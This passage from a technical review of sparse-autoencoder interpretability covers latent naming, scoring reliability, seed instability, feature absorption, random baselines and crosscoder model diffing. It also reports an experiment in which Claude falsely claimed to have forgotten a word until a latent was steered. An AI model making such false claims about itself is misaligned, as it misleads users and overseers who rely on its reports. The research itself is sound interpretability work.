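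"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that the more often a word occurred in the text, the more likely it was to have its own latent. The chance reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion living latents. A concept without its own latent may still be represented by several others together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would jointly pick out New York City, but a search for a New York City latent would find neither.

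### How a latent gets its name

A freshly trained latent has an index number, an encoder direction and a decoder vector. To give it a name, researchers usually take these steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the network and record where the latent is active.
2. Pick some of those passages and mark the tokens on which it was active.
3. Have a person or a language model describe what the marked tokens have in common.
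4. Test whether the description predicts the latent's activity on other passages.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated all four. For each latent, they showed Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, at an estimated cost of $200 per million latents. One latent was active in phrases such as "want to quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and "a return of responsibility". Llama described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal. A person might have written "going back". Llama's description doesn't quite fit the third phrase, where "return" is a noun.

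A feature's name depends on which passages are used to write it. Descriptions based only on the passages with the strongest activity were short and specific but often failed on passages with weaker activity. Descriptions based on the full range covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to mean much, such as "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts".

Templeton and colleagues saw the same gradient in their best-known latent. At its strongest, it was active almost only on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but at weaker levels it was also active on other bridges and tourist attractions. The name "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the strongest activity, and whether the weaker activity reflects a related meaning, interference or noise is a judgement call. Templeton and colleagues argue that the strongest activity matters most because it has the most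 effect on the model.

### Scoring the description

For the detection score, a second language model reads the description and a set of new passages and predicts which passages activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues compared methods using 100 active and 100 inactive passages per latent. If the model accepts 80 of the active passages and wrongly accepts 10 of the inactive ones, its accuracy is (80 + 90)/200 = 85%.

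This result overstates how useful the description is, because active passages are much rarer than inactive ones in ordinary text. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical latent is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000. Given 10,000 passages of which one is active, the same scorer would wrongly accept about 1,000. A description can therefore separate two prepared sets of passages and still be nearly useless for predicting where the latent will be active. Using inactive passages close in meaning to the active ones would make the test stricter, and Paulo and colleagues say that the selection of inactive examples needs more work.

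Two other common scoring methods work on single tokens. In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the latent is on each token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked in a passage. Fuzzing scores matched human ratings of 81 descriptions most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

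van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked a more basic question, whether a latent keeps its score when an experimenter changes something that shouldn't matter. They used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and measured the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between latents. The table gives this share for detection and fuzzing. A value near 1 means that latents keep their scores, and a value near 0 means that they don't.

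| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Model writing the description | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Source of the text | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of active passages | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Detection scores for individual latents stay stable under a rewording but not when new passages are drawn from the same source. The ten best-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. The average over all latents hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only the average would miss this. Some sensitivity to the source of the text is reasonable, since a latent for code should look different on Wikipedia, but the scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text.

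Fuzzing did poorly on this measure of stability, even though its scores agree well with human ratings. These results can be partly reconciled, because the stability measure is low whenever latents differ little from one another, even if the noise is modest, and the human comparison used one fixed set of descriptions. Still, a single score for a single latent is weak evidence that its name is right. Scores are also a weak basis for comparing types of SAE. On Apertus, the type of SAE accounted for 11% of the variance in detection scores and the source of the text for 50%.

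### Where human concepts return

An SAE trains without labels, but nobody reads millions of latents, and the ways of narrowing them down rely on concepts that people already have. Templeton and colleagues mainly wrote a prompt about a topic and looked at which latents it activated. The most active ones often tracked punctuation or particular words, so they used sets of prompts and kept the latents that were active on all of them. They also wrote contrasting prompts and discarded any latent that was active on those. Prompts sorted by whether they involve a topic are labelled data, though the method uses only a handful, far fewer than a supervised probe would need.

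A language model that learned from human text will describe a latent in human words, and it will write a fluent sentence even when no natural description exists. Researchers can then discard latents whose descriptions score badly, which is sensible if the latents are junk. But a latent for a distinction nobody has thought of would probably also get a clumsy description and a low score, so it would be discarded too.

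Some low scores have more ordinary causes. A latent may depend on text further back than the 32 tokens in each passage, or it may be easier to describe by its effect on the model's output than by the text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6 because the passages that activated it shared no simple property except that such a word might come next.

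To catch such latents, they generated text with and without the latent turned up, and measured how much more likely a scorer model found the description after reading the altered text. If the description's probability rises from 1% to 4%, the score for that pair of texts is log 4, or about 1.4. On average, latents with lower fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test. So when no description fits the text that activates a latent, one can sometimes still fit the latent's effect on the model's output. It is hard to say whether the latents that remain unnamed are artefacts of training or features that people have no word for.

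### Steering as a test

An accurate description of a latent, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the network uses what it describes. Shi and colleagues therefore treat descriptions and interventions as support for claims of different strength. In steering, one such intervention, the researcher sets a latent to a chosen value while the model runs and compares the output with the normal one.

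Changing a latent from f to c adds (c − f) times its decoder vector to the activation. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Setting a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum made Claude mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. The researchers had named both latents from the text that activated them, so the changes in output were a separate check on the names.

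The strength of these interventions is a weakness. In the worked example, suppose the third latent's highest value is 2, which is also its current value. Setting it to 20 adds 18 × (0.6, 0.8) = (10.8, 14.4) and turns the activation (1.2, 1.6) into (12, 16), which is ten times as long. Results this far outside the normal range show what the direction can cause, but they show less about what it does at ordinary strength. Paulo and colleagues also point out that a strong enough intervention makes the output easy to describe in any direction, so they compared interventions of equal strength. Real latents still scored higher than random ones.

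The outcome measure needs the same care. He et al. looked for latents behind refusals in the Qwen3 models. They wrote one example, a request for help with hacking and a polite refusal, and picked latents that were active often and strongly on the refusal. They report that steering with these latents moved the models towards refusing. But they counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a latent that only made the model apologise before helping would pass as a refusal latent. They also chose the concept in advance, so the experiment tests control over a known behaviour rather than discovery.

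Removing a latent's activity is a gentler intervention, and shows whether the latent affects the output on a particular input. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents whose removal most lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, his team. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On other prompts, the influential latents mostly reflected the wording of the input or the upcoming output.

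### Findings that nobody had specified

In their work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues looked at computer code, where people can say exactly what is correct. They put a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python function, and one latent was active almost continuously from there on. The obvious name for it was "typo in Python", so they tested that name on other inputs. The latent was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it didn't respond to typos in general. It was active on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, so it wasn't limited to typos in code.

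The researchers settled on "errors in code" as the name for the latent. Increasing the latent on correct code made Claude produce an error message, and setting it far below zero on faulty code made Claude give the output the correct version would have produced. The researchers had chosen the domain and planted the first error, but they had not specified how general the latent would be. Each test could have ruled out the name they were using at the time, and several did. They don't claim that the latent covers every kind of error, and they suspect many other latents represent errors too.

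Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude claimed that it had. They already knew this was false, because the model's design makes forgetting impossible, but they didn't know which latents would be active just before the answer. They noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things. They say they might not have predicted this latent, and count that as an advantage over methods that start from a named concept.

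The result is surprising, but the experiment does not single out conflict as the cause of the false answer. Turning up a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer, and the experiment used only one prompt. The conflict latent was named for passages about people facing dilemmas, and readers could too easily infer from the name that Claude was facing one. Templeton and colleagues warn against a similar mistake, concluding from the presence of a latent for lies that the model lies.

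Researchers asked Claude several questions about itself, such as "What is it like to be you?", and removed latents that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for ghosts and souls, being trapped, saying "I'm fine" insincerely, and fictional characters who realise that they are fictional. Nobody had specified these concepts in advance. A model could use such latents harmlessly, for instance to deny that it has feelings, and the experiment did not test how Claude used them.

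Templeton and colleagues checked, for a few latents, whether a simpler method could find the same concepts. They subtracted the activations on the contrasting prompts from those on the matching ones, which gives a direction without a dictionary. They could not interpret the passages that activated these directions most, and steering with the directions mostly failed. The test was hard for the simpler method because it had only a handful of examples per concept, and they don't claim that the result holds with more data.

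Human guesses about a network's features can be wrong. Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello first looked for features that record whether a square holds a black or a white piece, but the network represented whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Learning a dictionary of features would not have required the black-or-white assumption, though someone would still have had to recognise the correct distinction from a list of board positions.

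More recent work has tried to make browsing less dependent on a query. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT5-mini describe all 36,864 latents from one layer of SmolLM2, a small language model, using the 16 passages that activated each latent most strongly. They drew a map that places latents with similar descriptions close together, then zoomed in on small, isolated regions without a list of concepts to look for. In the punctuation region, they found a rare latent for dashes and list markers, which a search by topic would probably have missed. They identified it by reading its description and passages, without steering the model.

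The map arranges descriptions rather than decoder vectors, so any quirk of the describing model shows up in the map. This seems to have happened with the double angle brackets in the prompt. Marcílio-Jr and Eler told GPT5-mini that the brackets enclosed the token on which the latent was active, but several descriptions mention them as part of the meaning, and one refers to tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The researchers list placeholder markers of this kind among the concepts that their map exposed. Some of the original text may have contained such brackets, but GPT5-mini more likely described the researchers' own highlighting.

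Deliberately leaving out a concept gives a cleaner test, because the experimenters know what is missing. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes SAEs trained on a set of photographs with one class, a fish called the tench, held out. The researchers then put the tench back and measured how well small groups of latents picked out each class. They suggest that if one concept scores worse than before while the others hold steady, it may be new to the SAE, and that this could help to find anomalies or new scientific concepts. However, the scores depend on labelled photographs of the tench, so someone must already have identified the class.

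## How far learned features depend on the method

The sparsity penalty may favour one latent where the network has two features. Some of the structure in a dictionary therefore comes from the network and some from the training objective, and researchers can't tell which is which from the latents alone. They can partly separate the two by working out what the objective rewards, and by checking what remains when they change the seed or replace some part of the system with random numbers.

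### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a network represents two features along perpendicular directions of length 1, and they always occur together at strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for each feature has an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 when they occur. A single latent along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs the same activation, (1, 1), at a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the merged latent. A penalty on the number of active latents favours it even more, since it uses one latent instead of two.

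This merger does little harm because the two features never occur separately. Reducing the penalty in the same way causes more trouble when one feature implies another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Let (1, 0) be the direction for starting with L and (0, 1) the direction for what is specific to "lion". The activation on "lion" is (1, 1), and separate latents incur a penalty of 2. A lion latent that points along the diagonal can reconstruct the whole activation alone, with a penalty of 1.41. The general latent then stays inactive on "lion", although it is still active on "lamp" and "letter".

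This is called feature absorption. A researcher who inspects the general latent sees a simple rule with an odd exception and may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the first letter of "lion".

Feature splitting is a related effect that appears as dictionaries grow. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) discusses a case from early work on SAEs in which a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, while a larger one had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII text in base64. Replacing the general latent with specific ones lowers the sparsity penalty. A general latent plus a specific one adds 2 to the penalty on each token, while a specific latent that includes the general direction adds 1.41. Once every kind of base64 text has its own latent, the general one is no longer needed for reconstruction.

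Dorrell derived conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet under the L1 objective, without assuming anything about how the data arose. For two perpendicular latents, one condition amounts to requiring that while either is inactive, the other is sometimes above its average activity and sometimes below it. Two independent features meet this condition, but a lion latent and a general L latent do not, because the lion latent is always inactive when the general one is. More generally, an optimal dictionary cannot contain a latent that is active only while another latent is active, even if the network has a feature that behaves that way. Splitting is therefore poor evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

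Widening the dictionary does not produce a final list of features either. Dorrell finds that, in the limit of an extremely wide dictionary, the optimum has a separate latent for every direction in which a data point lies. His analysis leaves out the limits of a real encoder, so training may not always reach this optimum. Still, real SAEs met his conditions on their own training data, though they increasingly failed them on data less similar to it.

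More training data doesn't seem to fix absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference versions trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often did better on a standard measure of absorption, as one would expect if absorption comes mainly from the training objective.

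### Changing only the seed

An SAE starts from random weights, and Paulo and Belrose tested how much those weights matter. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Since latents have no natural order, they matched the latents of two dictionaries by maximising the total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which is still much closer than chance because random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

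Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, each with 131,000 latents, shared only about 30% of them. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,000 latents each shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The shared fraction was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

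Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The latent it was matched with in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss something that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

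In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of latent fails to reappear across runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent in one dictionary had a match in the other 95. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in roughly 75% of the runs. This is far above the 30% and 42% in the earlier study, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so the figures don't contradict each other.

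Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They mostly responded to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions and 11% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 distinguished the two kinds with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

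Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of latents by removing them from the reconstruction and passing the result back to GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because the unstable ones are less active. Removing the unstable ones still harmed the reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. So seed dependence matters less for the dictionary as a whole than the count of unshared latents suggests. But these results are averages over ordinary text, and a latent that hardly affects the averages may still matter to a researcher looking for one rare behaviour.

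### Different latents in the same subspace

A latent can fail to reappear even when both dictionaries cover the same part of the activation space. Suppose one run finds the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another finds

(2, 2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3

These are also perpendicular to one another and have length 1. The highest cosine similarity between any latent in the first run and any in the second is 2/3, just below the threshold of 0.7. No latents match under this rule, even though both runs span the same three-dimensional space.

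Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one run accounted well for those of other runs. Some overlap was inevitable, because the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole space has, and two subspaces of that size must overlap. Better evidence comes from a classifier that learned to recognise unstable latents by their decoder vectors in one dictionary and worked almost as well on dictionaries from other seeds. The unstable latents therefore lie in a recognisable region.

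In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in generic directions of a 32-dimensional space and 20 more in a single plane. Runs with different seeds almost always recovered the generic features, but latents for the 20 crowded features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding can therefore cause the instability, though the researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

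The type of SAE also makes a large difference. The table compares types with similar numbers of active latents on the same layer of GPT-2.

| Type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

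Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 dictionaries agreed more across seeds than TopK ones. But the L1 penalty favors merged latents in every run, so different runs could agree on the same distortion. Agreement across seeds therefore can't rule out that the result depends on the training objective.

More training reduces instability only up to a point. With TopK, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by pooling latents from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and briefly training a new dictionary from them. This dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

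Ghosh and colleagues show that a dictionary can reconstruct well before its latents stop changing. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to match the latents of a BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma-2-2B to those of a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of matched latents was 2% after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's by 25 million. Two of their three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. Runs with different seeds might agree less.

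Learned features also depend on the choice of training data. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations that were far apart instead of sampling at random, automatic interpretability scores rose in 79% of the comparisons, but reconstruction got worse. A researcher could therefore make the latents look more interpretable by changing the training sample, without changing the network.

### What identifiability would require

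Ghosh and colleagues set out four conditions under which training on less data would eventually produce the same features as training on more:

- Both runs optimise the same objective.
- There is enough data for the measured loss to approach the true average loss.
- Training reaches the best solution, or comes close to it.
- All the best solutions contain the same features.

More data does not guarantee the last condition, identifiability. The third condition can fail independently. Paulo and Belrose attribute the features' dependence on the random seed to the many local optima of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) loss, where training can get stuck.

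*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proposes a definition of near-identifiability that researchers can test without knowing the true features. A sparse autoencoder is nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same decoder vectors and almost the same latent activity on each input, apart from the order and sign of the latents. This is a minimum requirement, because two runs that disagree cannot both have found the network's real features. Runs that meet it may still agree on the wrong features.

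Agreement on the decoder vectors is not enough. Take a dictionary with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and an activation of (1, 2). There are at least two ways to rebuild it exactly with two active latents:

- 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1)
- 0.67 × (0, 1) + 1.67 × (0.6, 0.8)

A limit of two active latents does not favour either combination, so two encoders could use different latents for the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries have this problem no matter how stably an SAE learns them. An L1 penalty would favour the combination with the lower penalty, 2.33 rather than 3. This may be one reason why dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty vary less between seeds.

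Their positive theorem requires a low reconstruction error, sufficiently varied data, and latents that remain distinct when they occur together. For the last requirement they adapt a condition from signal processing. If z lists the strengths of the active latents and D is the matrix of decoder vectors, then

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. Perpendicular latents have δ = 0. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), strengths of 1 and −1 give the vector (0.4, −0.8), whose squared length is 0.8 instead of 2. That ratio of 0.4 means δ must be at least 0.6. Checking every possible combination of latents would take far too long, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations that arise from pairs of real inputs.

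The varied-data requirement excludes the kind of hierarchy that causes absorption. Under this requirement, no latent may always occur with another, so a dictionary with separate latents for "lion" and "starts with L" would violate it. The theorem can guarantee that two runs agree only if the learned latents do not form such a hierarchy.

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE. First they let latents have negative strengths, because ordinary SAEs often use two latents for a direction and its opposite. Then they added a penalty for latents that are not distinct enough. Finally they replaced the single encoder pass with five steps, each of which can correct the previous one.

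The table shows the result of adding these changes one after another. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. If each run has 40 active latents and they share 23, the overlap is 23/57, or about 0.40.

| Version | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
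| With negative strengths | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With distinctness penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

The full version is almost perfectly reproducible on the simplest synthetic data. It reconstructs Pythia's activations best, but its overlap there is slightly below that of plain TopK. Negative strengths alone gave the best overlap on Pythia, but with somewhat worse reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution for the five-step encoder. They have a definition, a guarantee under stated conditions and a partial improvement in practice, but not yet an SAE that is identifiable on a language model.

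### Random networks and random dictionaries

Another way to test a method is to apply it where there should be nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The latents' automatic interpretability scores were similar to those of latents from trained transformers, as were other quality measures. The retitled version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to many settings.

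The scores do measure something. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a latent can respond consistently to one word. But that pattern comes from the text, so a high score is no evidence that the network has learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and found that stability does distinguish the trained network from the random one. Many latents recurred across seeds on the trained network but few did on the random one, even though the descriptions of the random network's latents could still score well.

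In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. They began with synthetic data, for which they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the advantage of settings that matched the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

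In the more realistic version, some features occurred in about one input in 16 and others in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests dictionaries inside one another) recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. An SAE can reconstruct its inputs well while recovering few of the true features because, with these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature activity.

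Three types also failed when every feature was equally common, so rarity does not fully explain the failures. In that test, BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9% of them. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information, so the failures came from the methods. The percentages do not carry over to language models, because the synthetic features were independent and pointed in random directions, which may not be true of a real network's features.

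For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines, all trained on the same data as a normal SAE:

- The **frozen decoder** keeps its random decoder vectors throughout. Only the encoder and the offsets can learn.
- The **frozen encoder** keeps its random encoder directions, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. The thresholds and the decoder can learn.
- The **soft-frozen decoder** may adjust its decoder vectors, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

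Decoder vectors moved little early in training, which prompted the addition of the soft-frozen version. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder vectors were still close to their initial values.

The main tests used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The researchers measured interpretability with detection scores. For sparse probing, they trained a probe on the single latent whose activity best separated examples of a concept from other examples. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer about the language spoken there as French.

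In the headline results, the baselines score close to trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, the baseline score for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder, while the one for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The full results for BatchTopK show larger gaps.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
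|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Across models, layers and types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each version had only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal.

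The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because its vectors can still move a long way towards real features. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of about 0.6 to any chosen perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the second figure to about 0.31. Scores fell from 0.73 to 0.68 on causal editing and from 0.66 to 0.64 on sparse probing. These losses are small, so this movement explains only part of the result.

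In all three baselines, some part of the SAE still learns from the trained network, and the tests add a selection step. Among 73,728 latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and sparse probing picks the best one. Causal editing also uses training to choose which latents to swap. So a good score can reflect dictionary size and selection as well as the quality of the latents.

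The benchmarks may be too imprecise to detect a real difference. On a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing, so their tie is weak evidence that they are equally good. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. He advises against using two of its measures and finds that the others are noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues relied on neither of those two, but the warning about noise also applies to their comparisons.

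Korznikov and colleagues describe their study as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs, and that seems right. The results show that someone who reports an interpretability score of 0.90 should also report what a partly random dictionary scores on the same test, but they don't show that trained dictionaries are random.

These baselines would fail a harder test, stability across seeds, because their vectors are kept at or near random starting points. Two frozen decoders with different seeds have unrelated vectors, so almost none would match. Two soft-frozen vectors that moved as far as possible towards the same feature would have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below 0.7. Many latents in fully trained dictionaries pass this test, so they cannot have stayed near their random starting points.

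### Known concepts and unknown ones

Researchers also disagree about what dictionaries are for. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues and Google DeepMind's interpretability team each reported that supervised probes on the original activations outperformed probes built on SAE latents for concepts people could already label. Korznikov and colleagues cite both results among the reasons to doubt SAEs, and DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority.

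Absorption may be one reason for the gap. In the earlier example, the activation was (1, 0) on "lamp" and (1, 1) on "lion". A supervised probe can learn the direction (1, 0), which gives 1 for both words. The general latent is active on "lamp" but not on "lion", so a probe that uses only this latent gets "lion" wrong. Adding the lion latent would fix the mistake. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on Gemma, the best single latent averaged 72% accuracy and the best five averaged 85%, which is consistent with SAEs often spreading a concept over several latents.

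Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that dictionaries are useful for discovering unknown concepts rather than for acting on known ones. This is a good answer to the benchmark results, since an unknown concept has no supervised probe. It also makes the reliability of individual latents more important, because researchers have no labels to check an unfamiliar latent against.

Once a researcher has a guess about what a latent represents, she can write new examples of the concept, including some on which the latent is inactive, and train an ordinary probe on the activations. If the latent had an exception caused by absorption, as with "lion", the probe could recover the missing cases. If the latent was active only on a few odd strings, the probe would probably fail on new examples of the supposed concept. Looking at dictionaries from several seeds could reveal more interpretable latents, since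 each run misses some. But even if a latent is missing from all of them, the network may still have the feature, because the objective may have led every run to merge or split it in the same way.

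## How crosscoders compare two models

Developers usually train a base model to predict text and then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller dataset, for example to turn it into a chat assistant. Model diffing aims to find what fine-tuning changes inside the model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect these changes to be limited and perhaps easier to understand than the whole model, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training.

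A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models. If a researcher instead trained one SAE on each model and looked for latents that appear in only one dictionary, many of the mismatches would have nothing to do with fine-tuning, because even SAEs trained on the same model differ from seed to seed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic, and also used it to follow latents through the layers of one model.

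### One set of latents, two decoders

Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes an activation from each model, x_base and x_chat, and computes one set of latents from the two together:

fᵢ = ReLU(pᵢ · x_base + qᵢ · x_chat + offset)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the encoder directions of latent i for the two models. Each latent also has two decoder vectors, uᵢ for the base model and vᵢ for the chat model:

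x̂_base = offset + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …

x̂_chat = offset + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

A latent is therefore equally active for both models, but it can add a different direction, or a different amount, to each reconstruction. The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and an L1 penalty:

L = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

If only the chat model represents a feature, a latent for it has no use for a base decoder vector, and the penalty pushes the length of uᵢ to zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths. Minder and colleagues use this version of the relative decoder norm:

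Δᵢ = ½ [1 + (‖vᵢ‖ − ‖uᵢ‖) / max(‖vᵢ‖, ‖uᵢ‖)]

A latent's score is 0 if only its base vector has any length, 0.5 if its base and chat vectors are equally long, and 1 if only its chat vector has any length. Latents that score from 0 to 0.1 count as base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and from 0.9 to 1 as chat-only. A chat-only latent therefore has a base vector at most a fifth as long as its chat vector, and a shared latent's shorter vector is at least 80% as long as the longer one.

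Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear clusters, and each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents. Most of these were not immediately interpretable. The decoder vectors of shared latents nearly always pointed in the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way, though they did not investigate this in depth.

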